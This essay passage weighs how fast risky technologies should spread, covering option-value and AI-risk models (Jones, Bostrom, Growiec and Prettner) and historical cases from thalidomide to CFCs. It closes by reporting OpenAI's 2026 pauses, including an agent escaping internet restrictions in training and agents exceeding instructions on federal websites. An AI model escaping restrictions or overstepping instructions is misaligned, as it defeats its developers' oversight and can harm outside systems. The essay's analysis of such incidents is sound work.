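The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids everything, including doing nothing. Requiring proof that every new drug is safe keeps some dangerous drugs off the market, but patients also die waiting for good ones, so the delay is itself a threat of harm. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they focus on one set of risks, usually the new and vivid ones. Marc Andreessen makes the opposite mistake when he counts the deaths that slower AI would cause but not those that faster AI might cause.

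Sunstein accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes. If the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability, he thought governments could reasonably guard against it, as long as they considered the cost of the precautions and any new risks they created. This works well for asteroids, because tracking them endangers nobody. It is less helpful for AI, because Cowen would reply that the worst outcome of holding AI back is also terrible.

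The philosopher Max More, who founded a movement in favour of enhancing human beings through technology, proposed the proactionary principle in 2004. It starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. It holds that anyone who wants to restrict an innovation should rely on science rather than popular fear, count the opportunities the restriction would destroy, and keep the restriction in proportion to the likely harm.

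In practice More's principle is fairly close to the Rio version, since both call for proportionate measures. More mainly disagrees with Wingspread about what to do when there is no good evidence, where he would let the innovator go ahead. But the failed forecasts of cheap electricity and thirteen-week holidays show that lost opportunities are as hard to estimate as avoided harms. A consistent sceptic should therefore distrust both estimates in More's calculation.

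### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British writer David Collingridge described a dilemma about timing. Early on, a society can easily change a technology, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built their jobs, habits and cities around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car, which a British royal commission in the 1900s thought caused no worse problem than the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

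Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to discover and correct, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem of unknown harms. By this reasoning, other things being equal, a country should prefer many small power stations that take two years to build over a few giant ones that take ten. The advice suits people who are sceptical of forecasts, because judging whether a decision can be reversed is usually easier than predicting its consequences.

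Collingridge's dilemma is a tendency with exceptions. The croppers, for example, knew what shearing frames would do to them while there were still few enough frames to smash. His advice to choose the more flexible technology can also mean giving up a much better one, and he couldn't measure that loss in advance.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately the French economist Claude Henry, worked out when it is better to delay an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher's example was whether to develop a wild area. Development would permanently destroy the wilderness, but if people wait, they can still develop the area next year, when they may know more about its value. The option value of waiting is the benefit of keeping the choice open until they know more.

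Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 10% chance of also doing irreversible harm of 150, regardless of when people adopt it.

| Choice | Result if safe (90%) | Result if harmful (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 20 | −130 | 5 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, adopt only if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait one period, learn nothing, adopt anyway | 10 | −140 | −5 |
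| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adopting now is worth 5, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting is still better if it reveals the truth about the harms, because people give up one period's benefit and avoid the whole risk. The option value of waiting is then 4. If waiting reveals nothing, adopting now is the best choice. If waiting might reveal the truth, it beats adopting now only when the chance of that is at least 56%.

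The answer also depends on how likely the harm is. If the probability is below about 7%, adopting now is better even if waiting would reveal everything. Above 13%, adopting now is worse than never adopting. Between 7% and 13%, a government should wait, but it will adopt now if it only compares doing so with never adopting.

Irreversibility matters just as much. Suppose the harm is 75 in each period, and people who discover it in the first period can withdraw the technology before the second. Adopting now is then worth 11.5, more than waiting. An economist who accepted all the original numbers could therefore recommend either adopting now or waiting, depending on whether people can withdraw the technology and what they will learn if they wait.

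### Spreading a technology gradually

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a technology that could spread through a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may have a disastrous use, which would come to light at a random date. From then on, every sector still using it would suffer damage at least as large as its own output, and some sectors could not switch back.

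In their main example, the chance that such a disaster exists is 20%, and if it exists it takes 20 years on average to appear. Every quiet year is therefore mildly good news. After *t* years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming is

0.2 × e^(−0.05*t*) / (0.8 + 0.2 × e^(−0.05*t*))

This probability falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Under the best policy, sectors where a disaster would do little damage adopt the technology first, and the more dangerous ones follow as the probability falls.

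Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology improves by 2% a year, that half the sectors using the new one can't switch back, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, society should take about 40 years to adopt it in every sector. If it improves by 3.8% a year, society should take almost 60.

In the model, a technology that improves faster should take longer to spread. This is partly because a more capable technology is assumed to do proportionately more damage, so faster improvement also makes a disaster worse. Delay also sacrifices a smaller share of the benefits when most of them lie far in the future. The formula implies that the first sectors should adopt the faster technology sooner, in about year 9 rather than year 18, but the most dangerous sectors should wait longer.

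These long delays depend on several assumptions. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so society gives up little by waiting at first. After 18 years the slower version is only 11% ahead. If a disaster would do less damage than the new technology's output is worth, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. The 20% probability is also a guess, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and Acemoglu and Lensman write that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about such numbers.

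The most important assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that the disaster comes to light at the same rate however few people use the technology. This is reasonable if researchers can find the dangers in a laboratory. But if people discover them mainly by using the technology, twenty years without a disaster would be weak evidence of safety if hardly anyone had used it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people something, and suggest that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

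They also show that firms will adopt a new technology too fast if they bear only part of the damage, and may adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media company. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but governments rarely know enough to set one. A simpler policy, the regulatory sandbox, lets low-risk sectors adopt the technology when they choose and makes the riskiest wait. The government then needs only a rough ranking of sectors by danger, which even a sceptic about prediction might be able to provide.

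### Speed limits

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning about a technology both by expanding its use and by waiting. Expanding its use risks spreading a dangerous technology that nobody can withdraw, while waiting delays the benefits. They assume that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and that it takes too much risk because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

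In one model, the regulator should cap how far a firm may expand a technology in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge. A firm that wants to go faster has to stop at the cap. A firm that goes slower probably has private information or is waiting for news, and since it is more willing to take risks than society is, anything that makes it hesitate would be a stronger reason for society to hesitate. The cap therefore gives the best guaranteed result however the firm learns.

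This solves a problem that would trouble a forecast sceptic, because the regulator doesn't need to know what the firm knows or how it will find out more. But the regulator still needs a starting probability that the technology is dangerous, values for the good and bad outcomes, and some idea of what it will learn itself. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reaches a similar result with a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on experiments.

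Koh and Sanguanmoo don't claim that AI needs such a cap today. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature, because AI systems have since become more powerful without causing significant harm, and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. This is a fair argument for learning by doing, though three years without significant harm are weak evidence about dangers that appear only in much stronger systems.

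### Growth against extinction

Option value is little help against a disaster that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. For an average American today it is about six, because people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000 a year. The 1% risk from another year of AI is then equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, while the gain is 10%, so the risk is worth taking. But a year of life becomes worth more to people as they get richer, and they should stop using AI when its value reaches ten years of consumption.

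If AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, how long people should use it depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, as economists often assume, they should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one in three chance of extinction along the way. If each doubling instead adds half as much as the last, they should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% risk of extinction. In that case, even unlimited wealth could raise today's well-being by only a sixth. If the yearly risk is 2%, people shouldn't use AI at all in either case.

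Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up". His second model does without them by treating extinction as a single gamble at the start and calculating the largest risk worth taking.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite | Growth of 10%, and life expectancy doubles to 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (each doubling adds almost as much as the last) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
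| Quickly (each doubling adds half as much as the last) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Very quickly (each doubling adds a quarter as much as the last) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When extra consumption loses its value quickly or very quickly, the promise of longer lives changes the answer far more than the promise of higher incomes. Extra money comes to matter little, but years of life gained are the same kind of thing as years lost and can outweigh them. In both cases, Andreessen's argument that AI will save lives is stronger than his argument from growth.

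The calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, since both give each person a 10% chance of dying. Jones admits that many people think extinction is much worse. He also leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to include this possibility. A mistake in the original code hid some of the cases where a pause is best, but the corrected version of August 2025 includes them.

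Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, examine the risk itself more closely. They divide it into the chance that AI able to do all human work arrives (*p₁*), that it takes over important decisions (*p₂*), that its goals conflict with human welfare (*p₃*), and that, if its goals are good at first, people can't correct them when they go wrong later (*p₄*). The probability of disaster is

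*p₁p₂p₃* + *p₁p₂*(1 − *p₃*)*p₄*

One set of values, which they label "Radically Agnostic", gives every step a 50% chance. This attitude, much like Cowen's, results in a 19% chance of catastrophe, but the figure depends on how they divided the question, as it does with a list of scenarios. If they had added another step that both routes to disaster required, such as the AI being able to overcome human resistance, and given it a 50% chance too, the result would have been about 9%.

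Their main result depends less on the exact figure. If extra consumption loses its value reasonably quickly, a planner acting for everyone should spend a great deal to reduce the risk, even when it is low, and may prefer not to build such AI if some risk always remains. If well-being can rise without limit, building it can be worth the risk, but the planner would still spend a lot on safety. The case for spending more on safety research therefore depends less on these assumptions than the case for any particular speed does.

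### Bostrom's risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to popularise worries about superintelligence, makes a case for building it fairly soon. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who has to decide when to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure ageing.

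He assumes that people now alive have about 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. If safety research reduces the risk every year, it may be better to wait. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but about one person in forty dies in the meantime. The best delay in years is

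(1/*r*) × ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

where *p₀* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m₀* is today's yearly death rate (1/40) and *m₁* is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. The table shows some results.

| Risk of launching today | Safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
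|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Slow safety progress can be a reason to launch at once, because waiting does little to reduce the risk. In this model, a 50% chance of dying now is better than never launching and being certain to die within a few decades, although someone who expects safety work to fail might reasonably prefer never to launch.

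Bostrom expects safety to progress fastest just after people have a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then test the system itself. In his more detailed models, the best plan is usually to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one version, the length of the pause depends on the results of safety tests. This is better than fixing a date in advance, and nobody has to predict the results.

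In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's paper is easiest to criticise for counting only people who are already alive, which gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. Bostrom cites his own 2003 paper, which showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if future people count and the delay makes extinction less likely.

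The 97% is hard to accept even for people now alive. Bostrom notes that the probability could also be read as the share of people who die. Under his first model, a launch certain to kill 96% of humanity would then be acceptable, provided the survivors lived for 1,400 years. I doubt many people would agree to that.

Bostrom doesn't recommend a policy in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and in a note introducing the online version he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He says a pause could do harm by coming too early and discrediting later warnings, by pushing research into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or by turning into a permanent ban. He adds that the old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while healthy young people lose less by waiting. So even people who agreed on the risk could disagree about the pace, much as hosiers and knitters disagreed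 about wide frames.

### Changing the direction instead of the speed

A government can also try to influence which technologies arrive first. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people from them. For example, a new virus does far less damage if people can already make vaccines quickly.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023), written a few weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delay does harm, but thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed. He calls his programme d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive" but also for "decentralised" and "democratic". It favours technologies that make it easier to protect people than to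 attack them, such as cleaner indoor air, better vaccines and software that can be mathematically proved free of certain flaws. In a follow-up in 2025, he suggested that governments should also build the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% or more for a year or two, in case AI became dangerous. A government could build this ability now and decide later whether to use it, so its value is largely option value.

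The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, explains why the order in which technologies arrive matters. Whether an invention is ruinous depends on what else people have, so a missile shield that comes before many countries have long-range missiles leads to a different world from one that comes after. He adds that choosing the order may not be enough, because there may be no defence against some dangerous technologies, and the only protection from those is never to develop them. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that it is never possible "to separate the lions from the lambs", because useful and harmful techniques lie so close together. Nielsen expects this to apply even to technologies that people develop for protection. For example, devices that connect brains to computers might help people keep up with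 AI, but could also create new ways to misuse it.

Forecast sceptics have reason to like this approach, because cleaner air would be worth having even if no engineered virus ever appeared. It also fits the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But it is hard to apply to AI itself, because the same program can find security flaws for a hospital or for a criminal, and judging which will benefit more requires a forecast about society.

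### What a forecast sceptic can supply

The table lists what someone has to put into each approach and which part a forecast sceptic would find hardest to estimate.

| Approach | What it requires | Hardest part for a sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Rio declaration | Signs of a serious threat | How much prevention is worth |
| Proactionary principle | Likely harms and lost opportunities | The lost opportunities |
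| Option value | Benefits, the harm and its probability, what people learn by waiting | What they will learn |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Growth rates, the chance of disaster, damage by sector | The chance of disaster |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | A starting probability, values for good and bad outcomes | The starting probability |
| Jones | Extra growth, longer lives, extinction risk | Extinction risk |
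| Bostrom | Risk today, the speed of safety progress, length of life afterwards | The speed of safety progress |
| Defensive technology | Which inventions favour defenders | Inventions with two uses |

Some inputs to a decision about how fast to adopt a technology are easy to find. Today's death rate is in official statistics, and engineers can often say whether users could switch back from a product. Other inputs, such as how much future generations count, are value judgements, and better forecasting would not help with those.

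A sceptic who can't estimate a risk can still look for the level at which the best choice changes, and ask whether the risk is above or below it. Sometimes she can't tell. In Jones's model of AI, the cutoff is about 5% if extra consumption loses value fairly quickly and AI doesn't extend lives. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk well above that and the median superforecaster put it well below, so the model can't settle their disagreement.

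Trying a technology on a small scale first is sometimes the best choice. Suppose again that a technology has a benefit of 10 in each period and a possible harm of 150, and that people can learn whether it is harmful only by using it. They could try it in a tenth of the economy, where the benefit is 1 and the possible harm is 15, and extend it to everyone in the second period if it proves safe. At a 10% risk of harm, the trial is worth 8.5 on average, compared with 5 for adopting everywhere at once. The trial is better than both immediate adoption and never adopting for any risk between about 7% and 44%, so a sceptic can choose it knowing only that the risk is somewhere in that range.

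She has to be confident that a small trial can do only a small amount of harm. That is reasonable for a new machine in a few factories. But if the technology can copy itself, as Joy feared, even a small trial could do the full 150 of harm. At a 10% risk, the trial would be worth −5, so she would do better to leave the technology alone.

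## Technologies that were slowed, and warnings that were ignored

Real numbers for a model of how fast to adopt a technology have to come from the past. Economists and historians have estimated the losses from holding back some useful technologies and from letting harmful ones spread after someone had warned about them. Every such estimate compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so much of the argument is about that alternative history.

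### Germany's nuclear power stations

After the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011, the German government immediately shut down almost half of the country's reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) uses hourly records of power stations to predict how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It then estimates how much extra pollution people breathed because of the closures and how many died from it.

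Coal-fired stations and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In a draft paper, Jarvis and his co-authors put the cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. Their estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year spread widely through posts such as Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). In the published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, but still concluded that the government would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the policy worthwhile.

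The estimate depends on what Germany would otherwise have done. A law from 2002 would have closed the last reactors by about 2022, but Angela Merkel's government extended their lives in 2010, a few months before Fukushima. The estimate is therefore much larger if we compare the phase-out with the 2010 plan than with the 2002 law. Supporters of the phase-out also argue that it built political support for wind and solar power, which hourly records can't confirm or rule out. If they are right, Germany would have burned some of the coal even with more reactors, because it would have had fewer wind turbines.

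The main harm from closing Germany's nuclear reactors, more deaths from coal pollution, was foreseeable. Coal already supplied more than 40% of German electricity in 2011, and scientists had known for decades that its smoke kills people. But doctors cannot identify which patients died because a reactor closed, whereas people had seen the Fukushima accident on television.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) asked what India had lost by not growing Golden Rice.

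Economists used an option-value model in reverse. They started from the fact that India had not adopted Golden Rice and calculated how large the government must have thought its costs were. The answer was at least $199 million a year for about a decade. They estimated that Indians lost 1.4 million years of life over that period because the rice was not adopted. *Ban on GMOs has a high price* (2015), published in Resource, attributed this loss to India's refusal to import the rice.

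The model counts Golden Rice as available from the early 2000s, which is generous. In October 2003 the campaign group EcoNexus (2003) pointed out that nobody had yet tested the rice for food or environmental safety. The first field trial took place in 2004, and a version with far more beta-carotene followed in 2005. In later trials in the Philippines, Golden Rice yielded less than ordinary rice. So part of the lost decade went to ordinary plant breeding, which would have taken years even without opposition. Defenders of the estimate can reply that strict rules on genetically modified crops slow breeding too, by making every trial harder to arrange. When Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) returned to the subject in *Golden Rice*, they asked in the subtitle whether the rice was still needed.

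The $199 million is also limited as evidence, because it would be the same whether Indian officials had weighed the dangers carefully or had never got round to a decision.

Some opponents had other reasons. EcoNexus thought the rice would divert money from cheaper ways to improve diets, such as growing leafy vegetables. If those cheaper methods had reached the same children, the rice would have saved fewer lives. The Institute of Agriculture and Trade Policy, writing about protests in the Philippines, said the central question was who controls the technology and what farmers can grow, a complaint similar to that of the Nottinghamshire knitters. The Philippines allowed farmers to grow Golden Rice in 2021, but a court stopped them in 2024.

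### Thalidomide and the price of slower drug approval

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia realised that it was causing severe limb defects. By then it had harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide. Only 17 of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration, had held up the drug's approval. The mothers of those 17 mostly got it as free samples or from abroad.

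The FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when the drug's harm came to light, as the Cato Institute (2024) points out, although the usual story is that the agency foresaw the danger and rejected it. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the company's safety data were poor, then read that the drug had damaged patients' nerves, and later asked about its safety in pregnancy. The delay prevented a disaster that nobody had precisely forecast, which gives people who doubt forecasts a strong argument for caution. But Kelsey's approach would have delayed a good drug with equally poor data for just as long.

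Grünenthal knew about the nerve damage caused by thalidomide well before it withdrew the drug. The birth defects were harder to foresee, since companies rarely tested drugs on pregnant animals, and thalidomide harms the unborn young of some species and strains but not others.

In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs work, in addition to proving that they are safe. This was an odd response to thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative, and two drug researchers quoted by the Cato Institute think the new law would not have kept it off the market. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, by the economist Sam Peltzman (1973), found that companies introduced about 42 drugs with new chemical ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962 but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to estimate how many such drugs companies would have introduced without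 the law.

He then looked for the law's benefits. If it kept useless drugs off the market, fewer new drugs should have disappointed doctors after 1962, and sales of new drugs should have held up better. He saw little sign of this. He concluded that the lost benefits of good drugs were much larger than the money saved on bad ones, and that the net effect was like a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases.

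McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the study in the same journal. The method's weakest point is that it relies on doctors to learn from experience which drugs work, and they often didn't. When the FDA reviewed some 3,400 drugs that it had approved before 1962, it judged about 1,050 of them ineffective. New drugs also became scarcer in other countries in the 1960s, so the law probably doesn't explain the whole fall. But according to an older Cato Institute paper, developing a drug cost about $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. New rules must account for some of that increase.

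The strongest recent support for Peltzman comes from the pandemic. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Every month of delay plainly led to more deaths, which is true of few drugs.

### Asbestos and leaded petrol

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects fourteen cases in which governments had some warning of a hazard. The warning about asbestos came in 1898, when a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, described the sharp, glass-like particles in the dust and the harm to workers' lungs. Britain introduced rules on asbestos dust in the early 1930s and banned asbestos fully in 1999.

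The agency's book includes an estimate that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, the ban would have spared about 34,000 people from disease and saved roughly €19 billion, mostly in building work and compensation. By 1965 researchers had linked asbestos to lung cancer and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, so the estimate doesn't rely on knowledge that people lacked. But asbestos also protected buildings and ships from fire, so a complete calculation would subtract any fire deaths that an earlier ban might have caused. That number depends on how good the substitutes were in 1965.

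Leaded petrol is a clear case of a correct forecast that governments ignored. In the 1920s American oil and car companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to make engines run smoothly. Five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery in October 1924. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned the following spring that lead poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. A government committee found no good reason for a ban and recommended more research, which the lead industry largely paid for over the next four decades. The United States began reducing lead in petrol in the 1970s, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

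Scott Grosse and colleagues estimated in 2002 that young American children scored 2.2 to 4.7 IQ points higher than they would have with the lead levels of the late 1970s. They valued the resulting gain in earnings at $110 billion to $319 billion for the children born each year. The range is wide because economists disagree about how much an IQ point adds to a person's pay. Even the lowest figure far exceeds the cost of refining petrol differently, though petrol accounts for only part of the gain because lead also disappeared from paint and food cans over this period.

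Henderson's warning was the kind of forecast about society that sceptics distrust, and it came true. He needed no new concepts to make it, because doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous and anyone could see how quickly people were buying cars.

### How many warnings were false?

A collection of ignored warnings that proved right can't show how often warnings prove wrong. The European Environment Agency acknowledged in its second volume, in 2013, that most of its cases involved early warnings that nobody acted on. To address this, the volume includes a chapter by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

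The chapter draws on a count by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the policy literature for claims that governments had regulated a minor or non-existent risk, and interviewed experts on regulation. They found 88 alleged false alarms, of which they accepted only four. Irish Environment lists these as the American response to swine flu, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin and on treating food with radiation, and the response to Southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In about 30 cases the evidence showed a real risk. In the rest, the risk was still uncertain or badly defined.

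Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, thought counting false alarms was an excellent idea but objected to the criteria. He argued that Hansen and his co-authors had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. The four false alarms make up less than 5% of all 88 cases, but about 12% of the roughly 34 cases left when the unsettled ones are excluded.

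The 88 cases are precautions that critics complained about, not a sample of all precautions, so neither percentage is the chance that a new precaution will prove unnecessary. Critics presumably chose their best examples, so a low count weakens their case. But a count of complaints misses the drugs and machines that no company developed. It also misses mistakes like the one Jarvis and his co-authors describe, because the danger of a nuclear accident is real even if avoiding it killed more people.

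Some mistakes are also far more noticeable than others, though people disagree about which. According to the European Environment Agency, the costs of prevention are usually "tangible, clearly allocated and often short term", while the costs of doing nothing are vague and come later. Critics of drug regulation argue that the harm caused by delay is harder to see. Children harmed by thalidomide can be identified, but nobody can identify a patient who died because a drug arrived five years late, so officials have more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one.

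Both accounts are right about their own cases. Companies notice what a rule costs them, and the public notices victims whose illness or injury a doctor can trace to a product. Asbestos killed people decades after they breathed it, and coal smoke kills people who might have died of the same diseases anyway. Neither group got much attention at the time, though a hasty decision harmed the first and a cautious one harmed the second. Even when they are rough, estimates like Peltzman's are useful, mainly because they draw attention to these victims.

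### Pauses that people could end

Most of the decisions above were hard to reverse, but scientists have also slowed a technology briefly while they learned more about it. In the early 1970s biologists discovered how to join DNA from different species and copy this "recombinant DNA" in bacteria. Some worried that a laboratory might accidentally make a new disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, such as putting tumour virus genes into bacteria.

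In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to restart most of the paused research on recombinant DNA, with stricter precautions for potentially more dangerous experiments. Some experiments would require bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which nobody had bred yet. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules in 1976, and began to relax them within a few years as evidence grew that the experiments were safer than people had feared. Bacteria were making human insulin by 1978, and patients could buy it in 1982.

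James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed Berg's letter but later called the whole exercise an overreaction. With hindsight he was right about the danger, but nobody knew that in 1974. The precaution delayed some laboratories by a year or two, and I know of no serious estimate of the value of the lost work. It was also unusually easy to organise, because few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and no company yet had a product to sell. The organisers also left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, which would have been much harder to agree on.

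Governments later had to slow the use of CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were already in millions of homes. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans within about four years, an easy first step because other sprays worked nearly as well. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing each spring. The chemists' warning had been correct but too mild, since nobody had foreseen this hole.

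In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century and to review the limits regularly. They soon decided this was too lenient, and rich countries stopped almost all production by 1996. Companies found other chemicals to use in refrigerators. Some of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too. The agreement worked without a good long-range forecast because governments could tighten it as they learned. It also helped that a handful of companies made most of the CFCs and expected to sell the substitutes.

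### Can technology be slowed?

Ray Kurzweil told Bill Joy that dangerous technologies were inevitable, and effective accelerationists think much the same. AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, looks for counterexamples. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of concerns about harm to other people.

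This definition rules out many of the easy examples, including the Wiltshire manufacturers who held off using gig mills because they feared for their own mills, and technologies that nobody expected to profit from. Nuclear power is a disputed case, since historians disagree about how much of its slowdown came from public fear and how much from construction costs. Human cloning is a better example. Scientists have been able to clone mammals since the 1990s, and some people would pay a great deal for a cloned child, but no one has produced a verified one.

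People also slowed Golden Rice and nuclear power in Germany for decades, whether or not they should have, so the claim that technology can't be slowed is false as a general rule. It is harder to dismiss the narrower claim that nobody can hold back a technology for long when it is very valuable, easy to hide and useful to rival states. Joy's model for giving up dangerous technologies was America's decision to abandon biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly built a huge programme to make them.

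### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

AI is valuable and rival states want it, so it is a good test of the narrower claim. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused some of its own work twice in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives the dates of the second.

| | Summer | Autumn |
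|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | A cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, linked to OpenAI's systems, and signs that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking | An AI agent in a training run got past internet restrictions |
| What stopped | At first, running the strongest models in research clusters with code or internet tools; then reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on models meant for release | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models |
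| How long | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning; the largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August | 20 September to 1 October |

The agent that prompted OpenAI's autumn pause reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) links the pause to different incidents, in which OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI announced the pause within hours of disclosing those incidents, but had begun it several days earlier.

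OpenAI used the time to rebuild its safeguards. During the first pause it isolated risky work from the internet and extended its monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't say how long the delays were. By November it was training its strongest models without live internet access, and it could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

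These are changes in procedure, and it is much harder to say whether they made the models safer. The agent got past the internet restrictions about a month after OpenAI described its new network controls, so the first pause didn't fix the problem it was meant to fix. It may still have helped OpenAI notice the second incident sooner, but nobody can tell without knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had carried on training.

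OpenAI was in a better position than anyone else to foresee the trouble, since it could watch its models' behaviour in training. Outsiders learned of the incidents on federal websites only weeks or months later. Grünenthal was in much the same position when it heard about nerve damage before the public did, but unlike Grünenthal, OpenAI stopped and published an account.

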